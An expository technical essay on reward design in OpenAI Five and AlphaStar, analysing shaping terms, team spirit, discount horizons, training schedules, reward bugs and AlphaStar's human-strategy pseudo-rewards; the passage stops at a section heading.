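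Gold fits the theorem much less well, because a hero keeps the reward for gold it has spent and even gets a little more for spending some of it in person. The total gold a hero has ever gained could still serve as its potential, and each reward would then be the change in that potential, as with health. But the leftover term at the end of the game is again a problem, because for gold it has no upper limit. The leftover is at most 2 for health and at most the value of all the buildings on the map for buildings, but a hero can keep gaining gold by killing creeps for as long as the game lasts. Experience, denies and deaths accumulate in the same way.

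The subtraction rule limits the problem in self-play, because two equally good teams gain gold at about the same rate and their gold rewards mostly cancel. It does not restore the guarantee, because a team that is far ahead could still increase its return by collecting more gold than its opponents instead of finishing the game, as long as the reward for the extra gold outweighed the loss from winning later.

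With ten heroes, the guarantee would have to come from the theorem's extension to several agents. Grześ describes two versions. Devlin and Kudenko's version requires all agents to share one potential, while the version by Lu and colleagues does not. Only the second could cover a term like health, since each hero has its own health. In either version, Grześ adds, a potential that is not zero at the end of the game can create a new equilibrium.

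### Who set the weights

Berner and colleagues write that they constructed the reward once, at the start of the project, based on team members' familiarity with Dota 2. They made "minor tweaks" when new versions of the game came out and found that their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well. In June 2018, OpenAI had said that its own Dota experts designed the reward and had adjusted the weights only a handful of times.

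The two versions mostly support this account, since the weights that matter most for a hero's ordinary play are the same in both. But if OpenAI added the exemption for the win after June 2018, that was a larger change than "minor tweaks" suggests. The timing of any adjustment is unknown. Berner and colleagues list, with dates, the major changes they made to the agent and its environment during the ten-month run, but they left out minor ones, such as improvements to the reward weights.

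"Worked fairly well" is the team's judgment of the whole system, because OpenAI published almost no tests of individual weights. Its reward ablation removed all the shaping terms together, and only the lane penalty had a separate experiment. Nobody has shown that −0.6 for a kill is better than −0.3 or zero. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the project's size and cost kept them from investigating every detail, and that they settled many details, "even some large ones", for historical reasons or after preliminary trials.

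## What OpenAI changed during training: team spirit and the horizon

OpenAI published no schedule for phasing out the shaping terms in OpenAI Five's reward. The final version still contained all twenty, along with the reward for winning. OpenAI may have made small adjustments to the weights without recording them, but removing the terms would have been a major change, and it reported no such change. The lane penalty came closest to disappearing, since it applied only until a randomly chosen time in each training game.

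During training, OpenAI raised both the horizon and team spirit, which is the degree to which teammates share their rewards. These settings act on the reward after the weights are applied, and raising them made winning count more for each hero relative to its own gold.

### Sharing the reward within a team

Let ρ be the reward a hero earns by itself and mean(ρ) the average of this number over the five heroes of its team. With team spirit τ (tau), the hero receives

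r = (1 − τ)ρ + τ·mean(ρ).

When team spirit (τ) is 0, each hero receives only the reward it earned, and when τ is 1, all five receive the team average. Suppose a hero dies in the first seconds of a game and earns a reward of −1. Leaving aside its lost health and whatever the killer gains, the team's average reward is −0.2. At τ = 0.3, the dead hero receives 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.76. The team's average is then subtracted from each enemy's reward, which adds 0.2 to it.

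| Team spirit | Hero who dies | Each of its four teammates | Each of the five enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.76 | −0.06 | +0.2 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The last column is constant because sharing a reward within a team doesn't change the team's average.

A low team spirit makes it easier to learn from a mistake like this one. At τ = 0 the hero that walked into danger receives the whole penalty, and its teammates' rewards don't change. At τ = 1 its penalty is a fifth as large and is mixed with the effects of whatever the other four heroes were doing. Berner and colleagues write that a lower team spirit reduces the variance of the gradient early in training. The gradient is the direction in which the learning algorithm adjusts the network, so less variance means more consistent adjustments. Each hero then gets clearer feedback on its own fighting.

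The drawback is that selfish heroes compete with their own teammates. If either of two heroes can land the blow that earns 300 gold, worth a reward of 1.8, the team's total reward is the same whichever hero lands it. But a hero that takes the gold gets (1 − τ) × 1.8 more reward than if it had left the gold to its teammate. The difference is 1.8 at τ = 0, 1.26 at τ = 0.3 and zero at τ = 1, so a hero has an incentive to take gold that a teammate could use better unless τ = 1.

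Team spirit also changes how solo rewards compare with team rewards. Averaging doesn't change a reward that all five heroes receive, such as the one for a tower, but a hero receives only 1 − 0.8τ times a reward it earns alone. At the start of a game, a tier 1 tower is worth as much to a hero as 375 gold of its own at τ = 0, about 490 at τ = 0.3 and 1,875 at τ = 1. A win is worth 833 gold at τ = 0 and about 4,170 at τ = 1. Each hero then values the tower relative to gold as the whole team would, since 1,875 gold is 375 for each of the five.

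### How team spirit rose

OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that it raised team spirit "from 0 to 1" over training, rounding the settings at the time, which were 0.2 at the start and 0.97 at the end. Those settings come from an earlier run than the one that produced the champion-beating agent. In August 2018, OpenAI reported that its newest version contained parameters that had been in training since 9 June, three days after the date of the model described in the June post. Berner and colleagues say the main run began on 30 June.

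In the main run, team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1. Berner and colleagues do not date the change, but they say they added an item called Divine Rapier only after team spirit had reached 1, and they added it on 28 November 2018. OpenAI Five therefore trained on a fully shared reward for at least the last four and a half months before its match against the world champions.

The professional commentator Blitz described the June 2018 version as "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". That fits a team spirit near 1, but it is one observer's impression, and OpenAI did not compare that version's play with that of an equally strong team with lower team spirit.

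The evidence for starting team spirit low comes from an ablation with five small runs, each with team spirit fixed at 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They covered roughly the first week of training and used batches an eighth the size of Rerun's. Berner and colleagues counted how many network updates each run needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating. The rating depends on games won, so it allows a fair comparison of runs trained on different rewards. The run with team spirit 0 learned fastest below a rating of 125, and the run with 0.5 learned fastest at 150 and 175.

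Those results support starting team spirit low and raising it as the agent improves. They give little evidence about how far it should rise, because a rating of 175 is still early in training, far below the final agent's 254. Berner and colleagues hypothesised that 1 would be best later on, since it matches what they wanted the team to maximise. No run in the ablation changed team spirit partway through, and the results come from single runs at a scale where identical runs differ by about 2 points.

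Early in the project, OpenAI also varied team spirit from game to game. It drew one of four fixed values at random for each training game and gave the agent an input identifying the value. The team hoped that mixing selfless and selfish games would lead the agent to explore different styles of play. After a short period it decided that this wasn't helping and fixed the input at one value. This left 128 unneeded parameters in the network, which later puzzled the team.

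### How far ahead rewards counted

The horizon H expresses the discount factor as a length of game time:

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is 0.133 seconds, the game time between two of the agent's steps. The formula comes from adding up the discount factors. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), so an agent that earned the same reward at every step forever would have a return worth 1/(1 − γ) steps of reward, or H seconds of it. Rewards further away than H still count, but a reward exactly H away counts for only about 37 per cent of its value.

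In June 2018 OpenAI used half-lives instead, meaning the delay after which a reward counts for half. The half-life is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the horizon. For γ = 0.998, the horizon is 0.133/0.002, or 67 seconds, and the half-life is 46 seconds. For γ = 0.9997, the horizon is 444 seconds and the half-life is about five minutes. OpenAI gave these two half-lives for the start and end of its run at the time.

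The table compares the three runs on the same scale. The formula gives the entries for half-lives and distant rewards, and most of the discount factors.

| Setting | Discount factor | Horizon | Half-life | Present value of a reward 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, start | 0.9978 | 60 s | 42 s | under 0.01% |
| June 2018 run, start | 0.998 | 67 s | 46 s | 0.01% |
| Rerun, start | 0.9993 | 180 s | 2.1 min | 4% |
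| Rerun, end | 0.9996 | 360 s | 4.2 min | 19% |
| June 2018 run, end | 0.9997 | 444 s | 5.1 min | 26% |
| Main run, end | 0.9998 | 840 s | 9.7 min | 49% |

These were long horizons for the time. OpenAI compared its half-lives with the longest in three earlier papers, which were 0.5, 4.4 and 46 seconds. The first paper introduced Proximal Policy Optimization, the learning algorithm that OpenAI Five used at a much larger scale. Researchers, including OpenAI's own, had generally believed that learning over long horizons would need new kinds of algorithm.

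Given how the training data was collected, it is surprising that a long horizon worked at all. The machines that played the training games sent off their data in stretches of 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, so a reward ten minutes after an action never appeared in the same stretch. The value function's prediction at the end of each stretch stood in for all the rewards after it. If rewards came at a steady rate, 57 per cent of the return at the start of a stretch would lie beyond its end with a 60-second horizon, and 96 per cent with an 840-second one. A long horizon therefore depends heavily on the value function, which predicts poorly at the start of training. This is a plausible reason to begin with a short horizon, although Berner and colleagues say only that they expected long-term planning from highly skilled agents and not from beginners.

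Berner and colleagues tested the horizon on an agent already trained with a horizon of 180 seconds. They continued its training in five versions, with horizons of 45, 90, 180, 360 and 720 seconds, and measured how often each version beat the original agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, though the gain shrank at the upper end. They concluded that their training could assign credit accurately over long periods and learn actions that maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead.

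The win rates are good evidence that a longer horizon helped a skilled agent. The conclusion about credit is less certain, because changing the horizon also changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Twenty minutes into a game, under the final weights, a unit of gold adds about 0.0022 to the reward of the hero that gains it, before any is shared with teammates. With a 60-second horizon, a win ten minutes later is worth about 0.0002 at that point, a tenth as much as one unit of gold. With an 840-second horizon, it is worth 2.4, or about 1,100 gold, and if team spirit is also 1, about 5,700 gold. The agent could therefore win more games because it had a stronger incentive to win, even if it planned no better than before.

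The longer horizon also raises the value of future gold and experience, but by less, because the game-time weighting discounts them further. An 840-second horizon for the win is effectively about 490 seconds for everything else.

OpenAI's other evidence for long-term planning, from June 2018, has a similar weakness. OpenAI observed that the agent gave up gold from creeps to group its heroes and attack towers, and took this as a sign that the agent was optimising over a long horizon. But the agent received reward directly for damaging and destroying towers, so it could prefer a tower to a few creeps even with quite a short horizon.

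### How OpenAI chose the schedules

During the ten-month run, the team changed settings mostly when progress levelled off. It tried changes directly on the main agent, keeping some and reversing others. Berner and colleagues do not claim that the resulting settings were the best available. They were especially critical of their own last-minute search for a better learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) before The International in August 2018. They came to think that human intuition under time pressure was a bad way to choose such numbers.

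The main run can't show which changes mattered either. OpenAI (2019) credited the victory over the world champions, after two defeats at The International, to eight times more training compute. But in the same months the team doubled the size of the network's memory layer and added new items and actions. Team spirit had reached 1 by November, and the horizon was rising toward 840 seconds, which it reached at an undated point in the run.

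### Rerun

OpenAI began a second training run, called Rerun, from scratch on 18 May 2019, a month after the match, using the final version of the code. The team wanted to check how much time it had saved by "surgery", its method of carrying a trained agent over to a changed network or game instead of starting again. Berner and colleagues give two end dates for Rerun, 12 June and 12 July. The later one must be right, because they also say that the run took two months and record a change on its 42nd day.

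Rerun followed a simplified schedule with four changes, each spread over one or two days.

| Day the change began | TrueSkill rating | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 210 | Team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 20 | 232 | Horizon from 180 to 360 seconds |
| 33 | 245 | Entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001 |
| 42 | 258 | Learning rate cut to a tenth |

The entropy coefficient sets the size of a bonus that encourages exploration by keeping the choice of actions varied. Of the things OpenAI reduced during training, this bonus is the closest to an extra reward, but it is part of the learning algorithm and does not depend on events in the game. The schedule did not include the 20 shaping terms. The team had planned to move to a team spirit of 1, a horizon of 840 seconds and a still lower learning rate, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level first. The team stopped Rerun when it was winning over 98 per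 cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, having used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's computation.

Rerun surpassed the final OpenAI Five without a fully shared reward or the longest horizon. Berner and colleagues listed the increase in the horizon from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that were "ultimately not important". That agrees with the shrinking gains in their earlier experiment.

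Rerun's result does not show that the lower settings were better, because Rerun had the final network, rules and items from its first day, while OpenAI Five had learned under a long series of older versions. That difference alone could explain the gap. OpenAI did not repeat Rerun with the original schedule or with team spirit kept at 0.3 throughout. Berner and colleagues believed that Rerun would have kept improving, partly because it had not yet reached the final horizon and learning rate.

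A team spirit of 0.8 is also much closer to full sharing than to selfishness. At that setting, a hero that takes 300 gold from a teammate gains 0.36 in reward, compared with 1.26 at 0.3. Rerun leaves open whether raising team spirit from 0.8 to 1 is worthwhile. The order of changes may have mattered. Divine Rapier was harmless in the main run but damaged training when it was available from the start, and OpenAI suspected that the lower team spirit was part of the reason.

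## Faults and side effects of the OpenAI Five reward

OpenAI reported several faults and odd behaviors during the OpenAI Five project. The reward directly caused some of them. For others it is only one possible cause, because the team changed several things at once or ran no controlled comparison.

### Five heroes in one lane

Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases in Dota 2, and creeps walk along all of them. At one stage OpenAI's agents began moving along a single lane in a group of five and fighting any opponent they met. Berner and colleagues describe this as a trap for the learning algorithm. The group earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because it lost the resources of the other lanes.

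The team responded with "lane assignments". At the start of each training game, the program assigned each hero to some of the lanes and included the assignment in what the agent observed. The reward then penalized heroes for being outside their assigned lanes. At the start of a game, this penalty was 0.15 a second, equal to the reward for 25 gold, so 15 seconds in the wrong lane cancelled the reward for a tier 1 tower (before any sharing with teammates).

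OpenAI deliberately distorted the reward by penalizing heroes for leaving their assigned lanes, even though leaving a lane is often the right move. In matches against people, OpenAI assigned every hero to all three lanes, so the penalty could not apply.

Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without lane assignments and found that the assignments gave little benefit. They concluded that the penalty "may not have been necessary in the end", though it may still have been necessary when the team introduced it. The main run began with a horizon of 60 seconds, whereas OpenAI's standard setting for small experiments was 180. Lost resources count for more with a longer horizon, which may have been enough to keep the agents out of the trap.

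The penalty also did not remove the agents' tendency to group together. The main run began after OpenAI had announced lane assignments, and its early agents still favored large group fights over gathering resources.

OpenAI handled a similar problem with Roshan, the neutral creature that guards the Aegis, by changing the game. Agents received a reward of 5 for taking the Aegis, but they couldn't learn from it until they had taken one. Early agents were far too weak to kill Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough they had learned never to go near him. OpenAI therefore randomized his health in training games between zero and its full value, so that even a weak team could sometimes kill him.

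### The penalty for reaching level 25

OpenAI disclosed in a June 2018 post that a bug had given the agent a large negative reward for reaching level 25, then the highest level a hero could reach. The agent received this penalty even though it earned a small reward for each point of experience that brought it to that level.

The faulty code still produced strong players. The version of 6 June won all its games against a team of OpenAI employees, a team of audience members ranked between the 90th and 99th percentiles of players, and a team from Valve, which makes Dota 2. It also won two of its first three games against each of two other teams, an amateur one at the 93rd percentile and a semi-professional one at the 99th.

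OpenAI Five played well despite a seriously faulty reward. In *Jsevillamol's Shortform*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Jsevillamol (2021) took this as tentative evidence against the common view that goals are brittle, meaning that a strong optimiser will amplify a small mistake in the reward. Jsevillamol called the example "hardly conclusive" and suggested deliberate experiments to find out how far one can distort a reward before behavior breaks down. A commenter replied that other features of the project, such as the large number of shaped rewards, might explain the result.

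That reply is somewhat persuasive, because the other terms of the reward were intact and the bug affected only what happened when a hero reached the top level, which comes late in a game if at all. The four games at OpenAI's event on 6 June lasted 15 to 32 minutes, probably too short for many heroes to reach that level. In longer training games, the bug gave the agent a reason to finish early or to stop collecting experience. OpenAI did not report whether the agent did either.

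The size of the bug's effect is also unknown. OpenAI published a chart comparing the old code with a corrected version, but the corrected version fixed several bugs, including rare crashes during training. In a Reddit discussion of the post, gwern read the chart as showing that the fixes sped up learning. He found the episode "troubling from a safety perspective" because a program can reach human-level play despite serious errors in its code.

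Both readings can be true. An error that affects only a rare situation causes few losses, so a team that judges its agent by wins may not notice it. The case is therefore weak evidence for or against the brittleness argument, which concerns errors that an agent can exploit or must work around all the time.

### More wins for the same reward

While debugging a failed change to the network, a team member found that replacing 128 of its learned parameters with zeros improved the agent, which then won about 55 per cent of its games against the unmodified version. That is a gain of only about 1 point on OpenAI's rating scale, but ten months of training were supposed to produce improvements of this kind.

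The 128 parameters were the ones left over from the early experiment with varying team spirit. Once that experiment ended, they were the same in every situation. Write g for the real observations that enter one layer of the network, E for the 128 leftover numbers, and W and B for the layer's weights and constants. The layer computes

W[g, E] + B = W[g, 0] + (W[0, E] + B).

The part in round brackets does not depend on the game, so E only adjusts B. The team had been content to leave E in place because the network could represent the same behaviors with or without it.

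Berner and colleagues believe that training missed the improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same while the win rate rose. Training reinforces behavior that increases reward, so it does not favor a change that leads to more wins but no more reward.

The published weights show how this could happen. With 5 for a win and −5 for a defeat, an agent that wins 55 per cent of its games gains an average of

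0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5

from the win term, compared with 0 for an evenly matched agent. That is less than half of what a barracks is worth at 30 minutes. If the total stayed about the same, the modified agent may have collected slightly less gold or destroyed slightly fewer buildings on its way to more wins. It is also possible that a gain of 0.5 was too small to see among the other rewards in a long game. In the first case, the shaping terms pulled against winning. In the second, they drowned it out.

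OpenAI did not test its explanation, for example by training those parameters on wins alone. The team also did not know why zero should be a special value. Moving the parameters in other random directions always made the agent worse. Something about the network, as well as the reward, may therefore have kept training away from zero.

### Divine Rapier

Divine Rapier is an unusual item because a hero that dies drops it, and any ally or enemy can then pick it up. Berner and colleagues found that it could cause a negative feedback loop in Rerun. As the agents began to use it, their reward and TrueSkill rating fell. When the team repeated the experiment with the item banned, the rating continued to improve.

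OpenAI saw no such effect in the main run, where the item was added only after team spirit had reached 1. The team hypothesizes that a valuable item that changes hands makes the rewards in a game more variable, which keeps the value function from learning to predict them reliably.

Team spirit determines how much a hero's reward depends on who holds the item. Suppose the holder makes a kill that earns a reward of 1.6 before subtracting the other team's average. At a team spirit of 0.3, Rerun's starting value, the holder receives about 1.2 and each teammate about 0.1. If a teammate had picked up the item and made the same kill, those two heroes' rewards would swap. At a team spirit of 1, every hero on the team receives 0.32 no matter who holds the item.

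This hypothesis covers only exchanges between allies. An enemy who picks up Divine Rapier changes the whole team's prospects at any level of team spirit. The main run also differed in that its agent had already trained for five months when OpenAI added the item. OpenAI generally tried to phase in new features, using them in a small share of training games at first. It reported no run that combined the item with a team spirit of 1 from the start, so the hypothesis remains untested.

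The agents could not learn to avoid buying the item, because scripts written by the team made the purchases. These purchases varied randomly during training, so the agents had to cope with whatever items they received.

### Style of play

Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five's style is hard to analyse rigorously and "is likely influenced by our shaped reward function", but they do not say which reward terms influenced it. Human players' comments give a rough picture of how the style changed.

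Early in training, the agent went for large group fights and neglected to build up resources for later. If it got ahead, it often won in under 20 minutes. If the other team avoided the early fights, the agent fell behind, could not recover and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Its matches against strong human teams in August 2018 fit this description. The table gives each game's length in minutes.

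| Opponent | Date | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of commentators | August 2018 | 22, 25 | 36 |
| Team Secret | August 2018 | 17 | 39, 49 |
| Two teams at The International | August 2018 | none | 46, 52 |
| Team Lithium | October 2018 | 32, 48, 49 | none |
| SG Esports | January 2019 | 24, 25, 26, 28 | none |
| Alliance | February 2019 | 17, 28, 32 | none |
| OG, the world champions | April 2019 | 21, 38 | none |

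In August the agent's wins all took 25 minutes or less, and its defeats all took more than 35. By October it could win long games too. The comparison is rough because some opponents surrendered early and the rules and choice of heroes changed between matches.

The weights may be one reason for the early style. In the earlier example of a kill, the killer's team gained 4.6 in total after the subtraction, about as much as the reward for 11 last hits, so winning a fight brought a large immediate reward. The short horizon at the start of training also gave little weight to being strong 20 minutes later. But losing a fight brought an equally large penalty, and OpenAI did not train agents with different weights to compare their styles.

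In June 2018 OpenAI reported that its agent gave early gold and experience to support heroes, which human teams usually give resources last. This made the team's damage peak sooner, and the agent used the advantage to win fights and end games quickly. Later agents concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, as people do. The reward doesn't favour any kind of hero, and no shaping term rewards concentrating resources, so the agents must have learned to do this from its consequences, such as more kills and more wins.

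A shaping term did not guarantee skill at the behavior it rewarded, either. The June 2018 reward included a bonus for last hits on top of the reward for gold, yet the commentator Blitz estimated that the agent last-hit about as well as the median player. It was much better at choosing objectives. It repeatedly gave up the lane that was safest for its own heroes to control the enemy's safest lane, a strategy Blitz said he learned only after eight years of play.

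The final agent moved its heroes around the map more often than people do. It also used up items and slow-recharging abilities more readily, while people tend to save them for a better opportunity. This could reflect a preference for early reward or simply good judgment, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

Some of OpenAI Five's odd behavior probably had little to do with the reward. In a Reddit question session after the match with the world champions, a player asked why the agent put four wards in the same spot. Wards are items that reveal part of the map, so four in one place are largely wasted. One team member guessed that the agent was clearing space for more valuable items. The session's host, OpenAI team member nadipity, pointed out that a script bought the wards, and that a hero with no free slot often used an unwanted item right away. The reward has no term for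 wards, so the agent could learn their value only through their effect on other things, but the scripted buying gave it a reason to get rid of them.

Another player thought that the agent reacted to what it saw and planned poorly for the long term. In response, a team member cited the first game against the world champions, in which the agent estimated its chance of winning at 95 per cent while the game looked even to most people. Soon afterwards it won a team fight and pushed into the enemy base. Berner and colleagues instead place the estimate after the agent had killed three opponents in a row, about 18 minutes into a 38-minute game. One correct forecast is weak evidence of planning, especially if the agent made it after the fight. The forecast also came from a separate part of the network, which learned to predict the winner and had very little influence on the agent's choices.

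### Training on winning alone

Rewarding only the result would have avoided the level-25 penalty, the lane penalty and any mismatch between reward and winning. OpenAI tested a win-only reward in an ablation with a horizon of about one hour. The agent reached a rating of 155, well above the scripted program, but learned much more slowly than the baseline trained on the shaped reward.

Berner and colleagues call the number of extra games needed "large" and give no single figure for it. They write in the main text that the shaping terms were "important for successful training", which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

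One likely cause of the slowness is that the algorithm received its training data in short stretches. Only the last of the roughly 78 stretches in a game contained a reward. In the others, the agent learned from changes in its value function's prediction of the result. That prediction has to become accurate near the end of the game before it can help with earlier stretches, which fits the agent's weak play in the opening.

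A win-only reward also goes to all five heroes equally, whatever the team spirit, so the agent trained from the start with the fully shared reward that OpenAI had found slows learning early in training. Some of the slowdown may come from this sharing and some from the longer horizon. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the baseline had a horizon of 180 seconds and OpenAI reported no run with the shaped reward and a one-hour horizon.

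Like the team spirit ablation, the win-only run was small and covered only early training, so nobody knows whether its agent would have stalled, caught up with the shaped agent or overtaken it. It might have overtaken the shaped agent if the shaping terms hold a skilled agent back, as the zeroed parameters suggest.

OpenAI could also have started with the shaped reward and switched to wins alone once the agent was good, but it reported no such run. In 2018, after the one-on-one bot had learned from wins alone, gwern suggested leaving this kind of simplification to the end. DeepMind had followed that order in Go, where AlphaGo learned partly from human games and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. OpenAI stopped developing OpenAI Five for competition after the April 2019 match, and Rerun, its last full-size run, kept the shaped reward.

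## AlphaStar: rewards for following human strategies, 2019

DeepMind gave AlphaStar the same reward for a game's result as its first StarCraft II agents: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Those agents, from 2017, never won a game with that reward, but AlphaStar reached the highest league of human players with it two years later. In between, DeepMind had added recordings of human games to almost every stage of training, including the reward. An AlphaStar agent could earn extra reward for resembling a strategy that a person had played.

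DeepMind's engineers chose which features of a strategy to compare and took the strategies themselves from recordings of human games, whereas OpenAI's engineers had decided which events in Dota 2 to reward.

### Individual incentives in the first league

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reports that the program beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. Every game was on the same map, and both sides played the Protoss faction, which TLO does not normally play. The agents had started by imitating human games and then played one another for 14 days in a "league", a growing population that keeps frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents. Each agent experienced up to 200 years of play.

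DeepMind gave each agent its own learning objective. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, and another might have to beat a range of rivals while building more of a certain kind of unit. Irpan's blog post *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (2019) describes this as a slightly different reward function for each agent, with some rewards for exploiting specific other agents.

The purpose of these rewards was to keep the agents' strategies diverse. In StarCraft II, as in rock-paper-scissors, no strategy beats all the others, so if the whole population converges on one plan, no opponent is left to expose its weakness. A reward for building an unusual unit keeps at least one agent playing an unusual strategy, and the rest have to learn to beat it.

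DeepMind published no weights for these incentives and no comparison with a league that lacked them. It adapted the objectives during training but gave no schedule, so it is unclear whether the rewards for particular units grew, shrank or moved to other units. It is also unclear how much the incentives affected play. Early in the league, agents favoured risky quick attacks with Photon Cannons (defensive buildings, here built near the enemy) or Dark Templars (invisible soldiers). Later agents dropped these for other plans, such as building more workers than usual or sacrificing two Oracles, a kind of aircraft, to disrupt the enemy's workers. A league with no individual incentives might have made the same change once its agents learned to defend against early attacks.

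The two professionals also met a variety of strategies because, according to Irpan, DeepMind picked the five agents that were hardest to exploit and used a different one in each game.

### Choosing opponents instead of changing rewards

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes the version of AlphaStar that DeepMind published in *Nature* that October. It played all three factions, saw the map through a camera view like a human player's, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The league now had three types of agent, which differed only in which opponents they faced, when the program saved a copy of them, and how often it reset them to their starting state. Agents no longer received personal rewards for beating a rival or building a unit.

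Matchmaking took over their job. The main agents, one for each faction, spent half their games against past members of the league, chosen by how hard they were to beat. If x is an agent's chance of beating an opponent, the program picks that opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p,

where the number p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Take p = 1 and three opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. Their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so the agent meets them in 7, 36 and 57 per cent of these games. The agent has a strong incentive to beat the third opponent, although a win against it still earns only 1.

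The other two types of agent looked for weaknesses. Main exploiters played against the main agents, and league exploiters played against the whole league. An exploiter needs no special reward for finding weaknesses, because it can win only by finding something that works against its opponents. But it can run into the same problem as in 2017, when agents that never won had nothing to learn from. An exploiter that won fewer than 20 per cent of its games against a main agent therefore played some of its games against earlier, weaker copies of that agent.

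### Why winning alone was not enough

League training determines which opponents an agent learns to beat, but it does not help the agent find a strategy that neither it nor its opponents have ever used. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. It would need to take thousands of suitable steps in a row before aircraft helped it win.

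*AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the system's lead developers, gives the example of the Banshee, an aircraft that can turn invisible. A player has to scout the opponent and see that its defences are weak, construct a series of buildings, produce the Banshee, research its invisibility, and then move, hide and reveal it at the right moments. If any step is missing, the player is worse off than if they hadn't tried the plan. If the plan needed ten decisions and an exploring agent made each one correctly a tenth of the time, it would complete the whole sequence once in ten billion attempts.

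The agent also has easier ways to improve, such as handling its existing units slightly better, which raises its win rate at once. This may explain why doubling the limit on the agent's actions unexpectedly lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411 in DeepMind's tests. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent's training went more toward refining its control of units than toward learning diverse strategies.

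OpenAI Five avoided part of this problem because scripts chose its purchases. AlphaStar had to learn what to build, and DeepMind used human games to narrow the search.

### The reward for the result

DeepMind did not discount the reward for winning or losing, so that it would "accurately reflect the true goal of winning games". The first decision of a game therefore received full credit for the result. Going without a discount is easier in StarCraft II than in Dota 2 because a game involves fewer decisions. AlphaStar waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations, so it made roughly 1,600 decisions in a game of about ten minutes, compared with 20,000 for OpenAI Five. Even with a discount factor of 0.9993, which OpenAI used in its comparison runs, AlphaStar's first decision would have received about a third of the final reward.

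Credit assignment was still hard, and training relied on a value function to estimate whether the agent's position was improving or worsening during a game. DeepMind made these estimates more reliable by including the opponent's side of the game in the value function's input during training. In a test against fixed opponents, the agent won 82 per cent of its games when trained with this information and 22 per cent when trained without it. The policy never received the information, and the value function is not used in real matches.

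A second technique, the upgoing policy update, addressed the problem that agents are penalized for good moves in lost games. Suppose the value function rates a position at 0, meaning an even game. The agent's first move raises the rating to 0.2 and its second to 0.5. Its third move is a blunder that drops the rating to −0.6, and it loses. An ordinary return gives all three moves the final reward of −1. The upgoing update follows the actual game only as long as the agent's next move is at least as good as predicted. At the blunder, it stops and uses the last prediction, 0.5, instead. The first move then counts as 0.5 better than expected, even though the agent lost. Adding this update to DeepMind's other methods raised the win rate against the fixed opponents from 73 to 82 per cent.

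Both techniques help an agent learn from the result without rewards for intermediate events, but they don't help it discover a Banshee strategy it has never carried out.

### How z summarises a strategy

DeepMind summarized what the player did in each recorded game as a statistic that Vinyals and colleagues call z. It consists of a build order and cumulative statistics. The build order lists, in order, the first 20 units and buildings the player constructed. The cumulative statistics record which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at some point in the game.

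AlphaStar's network took z as an input alongside its view of the game. During imitation learning, z came from the same game whose actions the network was copying. It gave the network information about the player's strategy in advance, so the network could learn which actions go with which strategy. In a tenth of cases, the program set z to zero, and the network had to imitate the player without this information.

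During reinforcement learning, the program drew a z at random from the human data, and the agent played its own game with that z as a target. The target could be a poor fit because z records what the human player built but not why. For example, a player may have built anti-aircraft weapons because the opponent had aircraft. An agent that follows the same z against ground troops builds weapons it doesn't need.

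### Measuring resemblance to z

The agent earned pseudo-rewards according to how closely its game matched z. DeepMind measured the mismatch in build orders by edit distance, the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. The example below uses invented lists of six items instead of 20. A Pylon powers other Protoss buildings, a Gateway trains soldiers such as the Zealot, an Assimilator collects gas, and a Cybernetics Core unlocks the Stargate, which produces aircraft such as the Oracle.

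| Position | Human build order in z | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pylon | Pylon | Pylon |
| 2 | Gateway | Gateway | Gateway |
| 3 | Assimilator | Zealot | Gateway |
| 4 | Cybernetics Core | Assimilator | Gateway |
| 5 | Stargate | Cybernetics Core | Zealot |
| 6 | Oracle | Stargate | Zealot |
| Positions that differ from z | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Edit distance from z | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Agent A follows the human plan but trains one Zealot partway through, which moves every later item down one place. Deleting the Zealot and adding an Oracle at the end restores the human list, so the edit distance is 2. Agent B abandons aircraft, and its edit distance is 4. A position-by-position comparison would rate the two agents as equally far from the plan.

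The cumulative statistics have no order, so an entry-by-entry comparison suits them. DeepMind used the Hamming distance, the number of entries in which two lists of equal length differ. Suppose the human game in z included a Stargate, an Oracle and a Carrier (a large warship), while the agent's game included a Stargate, an Oracle and a Zealot. The games differ on the Carrier and the Zealot, so the distance is 2. Since z records only whether something was present, one Oracle counts the same as ten, and an Oracle in the ninth minute counts the same as one in the third. An agent could in principle build a single token unit for the reward, though DeepMind reported no such behavior.

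These rewards are not potential-based, and DeepMind had no reason to make them so. An agent that ends a game close to z keeps the reward for it, much as an OpenAI Five hero kept the reward for gold it had spent. If the program took that reward back at the end of the game, the agent would have no lasting incentive to follow z.

### How much resemblance counted

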